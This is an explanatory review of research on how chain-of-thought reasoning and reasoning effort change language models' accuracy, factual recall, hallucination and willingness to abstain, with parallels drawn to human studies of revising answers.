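| *CaveBench* | OpenAI's Sol | 59.5% (low) | 74.0% (high) |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini | 15.5% (low) | 8.0% (high) |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% (none) | 10.6% (highest) |

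More reasoning usually helped, sometimes a great deal. It also made answers more consistent in Kelly and colleagues' test, whereas the step-by-step prompt made several models in the Wharton test less consistent. Training may have made the reasoning more dependable. But Kelly and colleagues also used much easier questions, so we can't tell from these two tests which difference mattered.

A little reasoning can bring most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning tokens and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort gave 78% of that improvement. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, scored 18 to 20 points lower at low effort.

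The benefit of more reasoning still depends on the type of task. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% at low effort and 97.5% at high. On visual questions, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the highest level made each item almost a hundred times as expensive and raised its correct answers from about two to nine. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. If a model has misread the picture, any further reasoning will mostly be based on wrong information.

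Reasoning learned in training seems to help with more kinds of task than the prompts of 2024 did. *GIM* (2026) measured the gain from each extra level of thinking. Between low and medium, spatial and intuitive problems gained the most, quantitative, procedural and logical problems gained slightly less, and problems about keeping to constraints gained less than half as much. However, the questions in *GIM* deliberately combine several kinds of thinking, so a "spatial" one may also involve calculation.

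There are two reasons to be cautious about these tests. First, turning reasoning off doesn't always produce direct answers. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, two Claude models did worse at low effort than with thinking switched off, because with it off they reasoned in the visible answer instead. Second, some of the samples are small. *CaveBench* reports that more effort took Sol from 40% to 100% on pendulums and from 70% to 50% on stressed transparent materials, but there were only ten questions of each kind. The drop on transparent materials is a difference of two questions, which could easily be chance. Gemini's drop from 31 right answers to 16 is less likely to be chance, because it was measured on 200 questions.

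### A medical model that did worse

As with Gemini, reasoning lowered the accuracy of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, gave it 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It got 47.6% right when told to answer with just a letter and 41.9% when told to think step by step. The step-by-step prompt made 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right.

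For one question, about which drug treats acute gout, the model's direct answer was colchicine, which is correct. Its chain of thought began with colchicine's use for acute attacks, moved on to side effects, and ended with allopurinol, which doctors use for long-term prevention. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that longer chains give errors more chances to accumulate, and that explicit steps may override patterns the model learned from medical texts.

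The loss may come partly from the scoring. The researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens and took the first valid letter as the answer. A step-by-step response often begins by discussing option A. In one published example the right answer is D, but the response is cut off during the discussion of option B, and the recorded answer is A. The recorded answer is also A in the gout example and in another about the longest cranial nerve. Across all the questions, the share of A answers rose from 45.9% with the direct prompt to 52.3% with the step-by-step one, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that their software failed to find a letter in only about 2% of responses, but it could still have picked the wrong letter in others.

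MedGemma-4B was also very sensitive to wording and layout. It scored 43.0% with a third prompt that gave only the question and the options, barely better than with the step-by-step prompt. Reordering the options changed its choice 59% of the time. Many of the 1,262 changes may therefore have had little to do with reasoning. Sadanandan and Behzadan's breakdown of the 4,183 questions also implies that 54% of direct answers were right, but they report 47.6%. The net loss of 238 answers is the same either way.

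The experiment is a good reason to test a prompt on the model that will use it. It covered only one small, specialised model with very little room to write, so it provides little evidence about current reasoning models.

### Longer chains and lower accuracy

Many studies have found that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Hu and colleagues call this finding consistent and add that wrong answers often have longer reasoning than right ones. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided responses to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was right 93.3% of the time in the third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4% of the time in the longest. Accuracy fell much less for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which was right 84.4% of the time in the longest group, a few percentage points below its best.

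As with the doctors' slow diagnoses, difficulty could explain both the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its errors, so we can't conclude that it should have stopped sooner. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on the same items and found that, allowing for the length of the question, models tended to write more on the items that took people longer.

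*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) removed this difference in difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question. It found that length hardly mattered for questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct attempt, or slightly shorter. Much shorter and much longer attempts were less accurate. This is better evidence for the curve, but an attempt may also run long because it went wrong early and the model kept trying to recover, in which case cutting it short wouldn't make it right.

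#### Errors that add up

One proposed cause of the fall is that each step can introduce a mistake. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that involve putting items in order by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30 and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50.

If every step had the same chance of error, a success rate of 78% over 10 steps would imply 47% over 30 and 29% over 50. Accuracy fell faster than that, so Guo and colleagues suggest that errors become more likely as the chain grows, because the model's attention is spread over more and more text. In their formula, GPT-4o's chance of error at step *d* is 0.02 + 0.001*d*. The chance of getting through *m* steps without an error is then at most

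exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001*m*(*m* + 1)/2)

which gives about 77% for 10 steps, 34% for 30 and 10% for 50. The formula fits well, but the researchers chose its numbers to fit these results, so the match doesn't confirm their explanation.

Because the experiment also varied how many steps a puzzle needed, which is a form of difficulty, it doesn't show that writing more than necessary does harm. When Guo and colleagues encouraged models to reason longer on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by about one point, which could be due to chance. Giving the models a program that searches for the solution worked far better. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, the 12 models got 76% to 94% right with the program and 17% to 42% without it.

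Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which a model must keep exact track of something through many changes. Most school word problems need few enough steps that a chain of thought still helps. Guo and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that the best length for a chain of thought gets shorter as models become more capable. A stronger model may do more in each step and so need fewer steps.

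#### Right answers that don't last

A model may also reach the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Hu and colleagues describe models that don't detect that they have finished and go on checking or trying other approaches. This extra reasoning can confirm a right answer but can't make it more correct.

This is a particular risk when a question has no definite answer and the model should say so. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports an experiment with five prompts, ranging from a request for a direct answer to a request for long reasoning. Models correctly recognised that a question was undetermined 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% of the time with the longest reasoning, and accuracy fell at each step. On ordinary questions, the prompts made almost no difference. Because the experiment changed only the instruction and kept the questions the same, question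 difficulty can't explain the fall. Longer reasoning probably gives a model more opportunities to find an answer that seems plausible.

#### Limiting the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model reasons too much is to stop it early. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, using questions about other people's beliefs. The hardest set, HiToM, has stories in which people move objects and sometimes deceive each other. Its questions involve up to four nested beliefs, such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks the pumpkin is?"

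OpenAI's o3 answered 83.8% of these questions correctly at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, got 55.8% right with reasoning switched off and 48.1% with it on. When the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it got 70.6%. Some reasoning therefore helped Qwen3-8B, but the benefit disappeared without a limit. On two easier sets of questions about beliefs and feelings, changing the effort setting made little difference.

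Gong and colleagues' explanation is that long reasoning adds confusion and can overwrite a correct first impression, because intermediate conclusions about beliefs, unlike those in mathematics, are hard to check. Their limit on response length could be a simpler explanation. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, so a model still reasoning at that point would have given no answer. Stopping the reasoning at 1,500 tokens would have left room for one. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,048 tokens of English. The same limit could have hurt o3's performance at high effort.

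Repeating the experiment with a higher length limit would show how much of the harm remains. Kelly and colleagues separately counted answers cut off by a length limit, and these made up only 2% of failures. None of the models they compared in detail at different effort levels did clearly worse with more reasoning, though the questions were simpler than ones about four-level beliefs.

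## Recalling facts while reasoning

Several newer models recall more facts when they reason first, even though many factual questions, unlike questions about arithmetic or nested beliefs, give them nothing to work out. For example, nobody can deduce the year in which an institution honoured an inventor, so a person has to remember it. Sprague and colleagues concluded from the models of 2024 that a chain of thought helps mainly by carrying out steps, which would imply that it should do little for such questions.

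### Reasoning on and off in one model

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The switch doesn't change what a model has stored, and the models had no access to search, so any gain must come from better use of the same knowledge. The models answered two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult factual questions. EntityQuestions fills names into templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", and the researchers used only four of its templates, chosen because they have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

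Each model answered every question up to 100 times in each mode. The researchers then estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right, known as pass@*k*. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with *k* = 100 it shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Reasoning raised the score for all three models on both sets of questions, often by more at higher values of *k*, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. If reasoning only made likely answers slightly more likely, a hundred attempts without it should have scored nearly as well. The models therefore seem almost unable to produce some right answers without reasoning. Someone who asks a question only once gets less of this benefit.

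There is little evidence that reasoning helped because the questions contained hidden steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as needing only one step, and reasoning gave no clearly larger gain on the questions labelled as complex, though there were too few of those to rule out a modest difference.

### Meaningless filler

One possible explanation is that the content of the reasoning hardly matters. A model does more computation before answering when it generates more tokens, even if the text is meaningless.

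Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original, then had the model answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler, and accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

To check whether the model had simply been better trained to answer with reasoning switched on, the researchers gave it the same sentence only once, still in reasoning mode. The model did better with the long filler than with the single sentence, so length itself helped. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and the correct year, 2018, with it on, although its reasoning had only restated the question and planned a search. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler,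 but gave a wrong year with the short one.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then shrank steadily as the researchers doubled the length to 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. This resembles the rise and fall in accuracy with longer chains of thought, but accumulating mistakes can't explain the fall here because repeated filler contains no steps that could go wrong. The unusual input may be a factor, since very long repetition is unlike anything the model normally reads.

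Earlier studies, from 2022 and 2023, found no benefit from filler. Researchers later showed that models could learn to use it with training. Training models to reason may have accidentally taught them something similar.

### Facts that lead to other facts

Filler never did quite as well as real reasoning, so the content must matter too. When Gekhman and colleagues read the reasoning, they found few logical steps but many facts related to the question. They suggest that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, and call this factual priming.

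The researchers used another model to extract a list of facts from each chain of thought. They removed facts that only repeated the question or that gave away either the correct answer or the model's final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered with reasoning turned off and the remaining facts supplied alongside each question. It did considerably better than with filler text of the same length, and the short list recovered most of the gain from reasoning, as measured over many attempts. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as the full reasoning and used far less text.

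When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king from the list and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again named Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

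This example may involve more than priming. Someone who has the first nine kings in order has also done some of the counting and only has to supply the next name. The wider results are better evidence, since most of the questions don't ask for a place in a sequence. A stricter version of the test also removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than filler.

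The share of the gain from each source depends on the measure. With one attempt per question, accuracy with real reasoning was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers left out a few questions for a later analysis. Accuracy with filler was only slightly lower, at 26.2% and 55.4%. The claim that recalled facts account for most of the benefit is based on the results over many attempts.

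### When a recalled fact is false

A chain of thought can contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, and the model then uses them to find its answer. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check each fact extracted from the chains of thought. On SimpleQA-Verified, chains whose facts were all true led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains containing at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

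Difficult questions could explain much of this gap, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the surrounding facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought with and without false facts on the same question. They used questions with at least ten chains of each kind and left out those that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of chains without them, then fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the line should have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers take as evidence that false facts lower accuracy even on the same question.

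This only partly rules out difficulty as an explanation. Chance alone can also lower the slope. Even if false facts had no effect and both kinds of chain had the same true success rate on each question, estimates from as few as ten clean chains would make some questions look easier than they are and others harder. These chance errors would not carry over to the chains with false facts, so the fitted slope would be less than 1. The average difference between the two kinds of chain on the same question would be a clearer measure.

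The researchers also observed the false facts rather than inserting them, so something else in the reasoning may have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, an October survey of 312 papers and company reports. A better test would insert a false fact into an otherwise unchanged chain of thought.

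Gekhman and colleagues found that selecting only chains of thought that mentioned facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and selecting only those whose facts were all true would raise it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions the corresponding rise is from 56.9% to 59.8%. Selecting for true facts requires a way to check them, and a system that can search for the facts could usually search for the answer instead. The researchers see more promise in rewarding true intermediate facts during training.

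#### Known facts that reasoning loses

Reasoning can also make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without reasoning. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared five sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), reasoning fixed 25% of the wrong direct answers (11.7% of all answers) and broke 14% of the right ones (7.5% of all answers). Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

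When the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reasoned before answering, it got 22% of its previously right answers wrong and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose seven points, because three quarters of its direct answers were wrong. The largest model corrected 26% of its wrong answers and got 10% of its right ones wrong, for a gain of four points.

Wang and colleagues use the term "thinking-induced hallucinations" for answers that were right when the model answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first. They found many passages such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure" in the reasoning that led to these wrong answers. Random variation probably explains some of these changes, and some of the changes from wrong to right. Comparing two direct answers to each question would show how often answers change by chance.

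A similar problem affects an estimate by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They took questions that two small Qwen3 models had got wrong and had a much larger model find the mistaken step. If the mistake was factual, the larger model turned it into a separate question, which the small model then answered on its own. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model now got the fact right. They conclude that the surrounding reasoning had led the model to misstate a fact it knew. That may often be true, but a second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck, and a question about one fact can be easier than the passage it came from.

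### Right, wrong and unanswered

In April 2025, OpenAI published a report on o3 and o4-mini that included results for PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. These results helped convince many people that year that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but o1 is a reasoning model too, so the figures don't compare models that reason with models that don't. The newer o3 also gave more right answers than o1, 59% against 47%.

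Both can rise together because a model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, split the share of questions answered wrongly into two parts:

share wrong = share answered × share of answers that are wrong

The table applies this to OpenAI's figures, counting every question without a right or wrong answer from the model as unanswered. It also includes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which GPT-5 mini could search a collection of documents.

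| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini with search, less reasoning | 41.2% | 16.6% | 42.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini with search, more reasoning | 53.0% | 8.0% | 39.0% | 13% |

o3 answered 92% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, which gives 33%. If it had answered only 63% of them, as o1 did, and got the same 36% wrong, its hallucination rate would have been about 23%. More than half of the increase over o1 therefore comes from answering more often. Even this may understate the effect, because the extra questions are probably the ones about which the model knows least. o4-mini is different. It answered more questions than o1 and got fewer right, and OpenAI pointed out that smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

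If a wrong answer does no more harm than a missing one, o3 is better than o1. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, o1 is better, with a score of 47 − 16 = 31 against 59 − 33 = 26 for o3.

#### More effort and more attempts

Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning within each of 14 models from 2025. They used three sets of factual questions and gave the models no search tool. They instructed most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy for most models. o4-mini, for instance, wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort but got almost the same share of questions right.

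Wrong answers often increased at higher reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. A few models, including Grok-3 mini, made fewer errors at higher effort. But Grok-3 mini abstained in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, and found the right answer only in the rest. For gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini, extra reasoning mostly changed how willing the model was to answer.

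Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly compared a little reasoning with a lot, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues accept that switching reasoning on can help but argue that the benefit soon levels off. A little reasoning may be enough for a model to recall most of the facts it can.

They also give a mathematical reason for a limit. Without outside information, everything a model writes comes from the question, its training and chance. Reasoning can't add information about the answer that training didn't leave in the model. Suppose there are *m* equally likely answers and the trained model contains *I* units of information about which is right. Then the chance of a right answer is at most

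(*I* + log 2) / log *m*

For a stranger's birthday, *m* is 365, and if the model has learned nothing about it, *I* is 0. The formula then gives an upper limit of 12% on the chance of success. The true chance is far lower, one in 365, and no amount of reasoning changes either number.

The limit has little bearing on facts that the model has stored but fails to retrieve, and filler and priming can help with these. Zhao and colleagues call such cases compute-limited and the birthday case information-limited. The two GPT-5 mini rows in the table compare reasoning with and without search, which can bring in new information. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points and halved the error rate. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning on the same questions left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by more than 10 points.

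### Training that rewards guessing

If more reasoning makes some models answer when they should abstain, the cause may be how developers train and test them. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whom Zhao and colleagues cite, argue that models hallucinate because the usual scoring rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer instead loses a point and abstaining still earns zero, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

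Some methods meant to reduce hallucination don't reward abstention either. Wang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of reasoned and direct attempts at the same question, so that the models were rewarded for reasoning only when it did better than answering directly. Factual accuracy improved on six sets of questions. But they gave +1 for an answer judged correct and −1 for any other, so they presumably penalized "I don't know" as much as a false answer.

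Made-up subjects are a useful test of whether a model abstains, because almost any information it gives about them is a hallucination. Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 of them for *PhantomBench* by recombining parts of real names, including "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". When asked where the crash took place, Google's Gemma 3 12B described a disaster in North Tarrytown, New York. Models did better when asked directly whether a subject existed than when the question assumed it did.

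Reasoning models made up information more often than most of the ordinary models in the comparison, though Gemma, an ordinary model, was the worst on most kinds of question. Jung and Gonen also cite Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), who found using their AbstentionBench tests that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. But more reasoning seemed to help within one model, gpt-oss-20b. When asked what an invented term meant, it gave a false explanation 55% of the time at low effort and 41% at medium effort. For questions about when a term originated, the rate fell from 55% to 31%.

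These figures include only responses that reached a final answer. At medium effort the model often ran into the length limit, and this may have happened mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Even so, the figures make it harder to blame extra reasoning alone for the poor abstention of reasoning models. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, where the questions did have answers, the same model made more errors at higher effort. Perhaps a longer search of memory makes it clearer that an invented subject doesn't exist, but turns up a plausible answer when the subject is real but obscure.

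### Errors about a given world

A model can also make false claims about information it has just received. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with small simulated rooms, chess positions and long records of commands typed into a computer. The researchers could score each claim without relying on anyone's judgment, because the simulation, the rules of chess or the computer's files determine what is true. These tests require little recall of facts, but they compare several amounts of reasoning in the same model.

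| Setting | Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Simulated rooms | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Computer records | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Computer records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 13.8% |

In the computer records, reasoning reduced both models' errors. In the simulated rooms, it made almost no difference overall, but Sonnet's error rate rose on questions about causes and consequences, such as which parts of a flooding room will still be passable later. It went from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the highest setting. GPT-5.5 showed no such rise. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events.

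The largest gain came in chess, where GPT-5.5's error rate was 48.3% without reasoning and 0.3% with it. Many of the questions ask for a yes or no, so 48.3% is close to the error rate from guessing. Working out what a chess move leads to takes several exact steps, and a chain of thought usually helps with such tasks. However, the researchers limited direct answers to 256 tokens, which left the model little room to write out its working.

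The computer records also included questions about whether the evidence was sufficient for an answer. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without reasoning, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention. That seems too strong, since the drop at medium effort amounts to about four questions out of roughly a hundred. Sonnet improved on the same questions, from 58.7% without reasoning to 64.4% at the highest setting.

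### Is there a trade-off?

It is still possible that making a model better at reasoning makes it less truthful. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a study in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same. If the change was in training, both versions of the model would have to start from the same base and differ only in that change. If the change was in how people use a model, the model and its other settings would have to stay fixed. The researchers would also have to measure both reasoning and factual reliability, because a longer chain of thought doesn't prove that reasoning has improved.

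None of the 58 sources met this standard, even with looser requirements for the size and certainty of the effects. One study compared 12 reasoning models with their counterparts. All four models trained first on worked demonstrations and then with rewards improved on two sets of factual questions. Three trained with rewards alone did worse on TriviaQA. The training method seems to matter, but the models also differed in their data and rewards, so the study can't isolate the effect of better reasoning.

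The finding means that figures such as OpenAI's for o3 are poor evidence for a general trade-off. The trade-off may still exist. Yu and colleagues say the question is unresolved, and the standard is demanding enough that existing studies could easily have missed a real trade-off.

### Errors that change form

Error rates may also not show a change in the kind of error. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The request was deliberately hard to satisfy, because computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences. Students looked up all the articles and found real papers that had not appeared in a journal (violations of the request), real papers with details altered to look like journal articles (distortions), and papers that didn't exist (fabrications).

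| Out of 250 references | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Distortion | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Fabrication | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| None of these | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |

With reasoning, both GPT-5.2 and Gemini followed the request much more often, but they also altered and invented more references. In Niimi's example, one of them moved a paper on forecasting from the conference NeurIPS to a journal and made up a volume and page numbers. Such an error is harder to notice than a correctly cited conference paper, because a reader who searches for the title will find a real work.

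Niimi describes this as trading honest violations for distortions. The last row, calculated from the other three by subtraction, is more favourable. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced 154 fewer violations and only 22 more distortions and fabrications. Most of the drop in violations was matched by an increase in references with none of these faults, though some of those had smaller mistakes. The rise in GPT-5.2's fabrications, from 20 to 27, could also be due to chance.

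The instructions required the models to supply ten articles, fill in every field and add no explanation, so the models had no acceptable way to abstain. Niimi recommends that people who design such systems allow "I don't know" as an answer. The experiment doesn't test whether reasoning would still increase distortions if the models could give that answer.

### People who don't know the answer

The difference between lacking information and struggling to recall it may also explain why deliberation over complex cases helped residents but not medical students. The residents probably had relevant knowledge they hadn't yet used, while the students may have been more likely to build on mistaken ideas. But neither diagnoses nor the statistical rules that Lawson and colleagues tested are isolated facts, so these studies don't show how well people recall a date after thinking longer.

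Gekhman and colleagues borrow the idea of priming from a theory of human memory that Collins and Loftus published in 1975. In this theory, thinking of one concept partly activates related ones and makes them easier to retrieve. Reading the word "doctor", for instance, makes people quicker to recognise "nurse". Similarly, related facts made the answer easier for the models to produce.

The process seems closer to deliberate recall than to priming. Priming in people is mostly automatic and often brief, whereas a model writes its facts down and can use all of them as input for every later token. This is more like what a person does when they list the kings in sequence to reach the tenth, or go through the alphabet to find a forgotten name. The parallel is looser for the filler, which resembles a person saying "let me think" while they keep searching their memory.

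Related facts can also get in people's way. In experiments Norman Slamecka published in 1968, people studied a list of words and then tried to recall them. Those who saw some of the words again as hints recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who had no hints. By contrast, a list of related facts usually helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human memory is therefore a useful source of ideas about why reasoning helps a model recall facts, but each idea needs to be tested in models, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their filler and fact lists.

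## Checking and correcting one's own answer

A review starts from an existing answer, unlike writing out steps or recalling related facts, which happen before there is one. The reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it, and can fail at any of these stages. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), divides self-correction in language models in the same way.

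Suppose someone working on the problem of the 48 crates answers 288 boxes instead of 263. To correct the answer, they first have to notice the error. They might do so by seeing that 288 boxes of six hold 1,728 bottles, which is every bottle the shop received, including the broken ones. They then have to find the missing subtraction, take away the 150 broken bottles and divide again. They could instead start over, but they may well forget the same step.

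### A fast answer and a considered one

To study how people revise their answers, psychologists use the two-response method, in which participants give a fast answer to each problem and then a considered one. Comparing the two answers shows how often participants correct a wrong answer and how often they replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The method works only if people don't deliberate before the first answer. Bago and De Neys (2017, *Fast logic?*) tried to prevent early deliberation in four experiments with 419 people. In the first, they asked for a fast answer. In another, they set a limit of three seconds, about as long as a separate group needed just to read the problems and click on something. In a third, they had people remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer, and in the fourth they combined the dots with the time limit.

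In some of the problems, a stereotype conflicted with the numbers. For example, a crowd contains five boxers and 995 IT technicians. If someone picked at random is strong, that person is still more likely to be a technician. In others, people had to judge whether a believable conclusion followed logically. For example, "Roses are flowers" doesn't follow from "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water." The fix and break rates in the table come from Bago and De Neys's counts.

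| | Stereotype problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Fix rate | 15% | 11% |
| Break rate | 10% | 8% |

Accuracy rose from 33% to 40% on the stereotype problems and from 46% to 48% on the logic problems between the first and final answers. Most of the correct final answers had been correct at first (74.8% on the stereotype problems and 87.6% on the logic problems).

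Each problem had only two possible answers, so some of the correct first answers could have been guesses. But when the stereotype and the numbers supported the same answer, people were right both times in 91% of cases, which is too often for guessing to explain. The time limit and the dots did not make correct first answers less common.

The review seems to have failed mainly because people didn't notice their errors. People who kept a wrong answer were about as confident as people who kept a right one. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in it initially and spent longer reviewing it, so doubt probably prompted the change. However, people also had these doubts about right answers that they then changed to wrong ones.

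Some of the improvement may only have reversed errors caused by rushing the first answer. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, final answers in a standard two-response test contained fewer errors than the hurried first answers, but no fewer than a control group's answers. Lawson and colleagues found the same among their participants who answered twice.

### Being told that an answer is wrong

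Experimenters can tell people which answers are wrong, so that they don't have to find the errors themselves. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people averaged 2.7 correct answers on an eight-question version of the reflection test. After learning which answers were wrong and trying those questions again, they averaged 3.9. They therefore corrected about 1.2 of their 5.3 errors, or 23%. The researchers suggest that the errors that remain after people are told about them are better evidence of weak mathematics than first errors are, because some first errors are only careless.

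Part of that gain could come from seeing the questions twice. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, controlled for this by giving all participants repeated bat-and-ball problems but telling only half the participants whether their answers were right. On average, the feedback had no significant effect beyond that of repetition. A few people did improve, and they spent longer thinking after being told they were wrong. Most of the others apparently couldn't find or fix the error even when they knew there was one.

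### Changing answers in an exam

Students taking exams choose which answers to revisit, and their changes usually help. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) examined the common advice to stick with a first answer by studying erasures on the multiple-choice tests of 1,561 students. According to the blog post *Why we should second guess ourselves* (2012), 51% of the changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. If every question is worth one mark, 100 changes therefore gain about 26 marks. An article from NYU's Stern business school mentions a review of 33 earlier studies, none of which found that students did worse by changing answers.

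Kruger and colleagues think the advice against changing answers survives partly because of regret. A student who changes a right answer to a wrong one thinks "if only I had left it alone", and feels worse than after failing to change a wrong answer. Students also remember such changes more vividly, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Myth*.

The counts cover only the answers that students chose to change, so we can't use them to calculate a fix rate or a break rate, or to conclude that students should change more answers. Students probably change the answers they doubt. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, students marked each answer as "guess" or "known". Most revisions ended in a right answer, and when students stuck with their first answer on the questions they were least sure of, they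 were wrong more than half the time. A student who reconsidered every answer might also change correct "known" answers to wrong ones.

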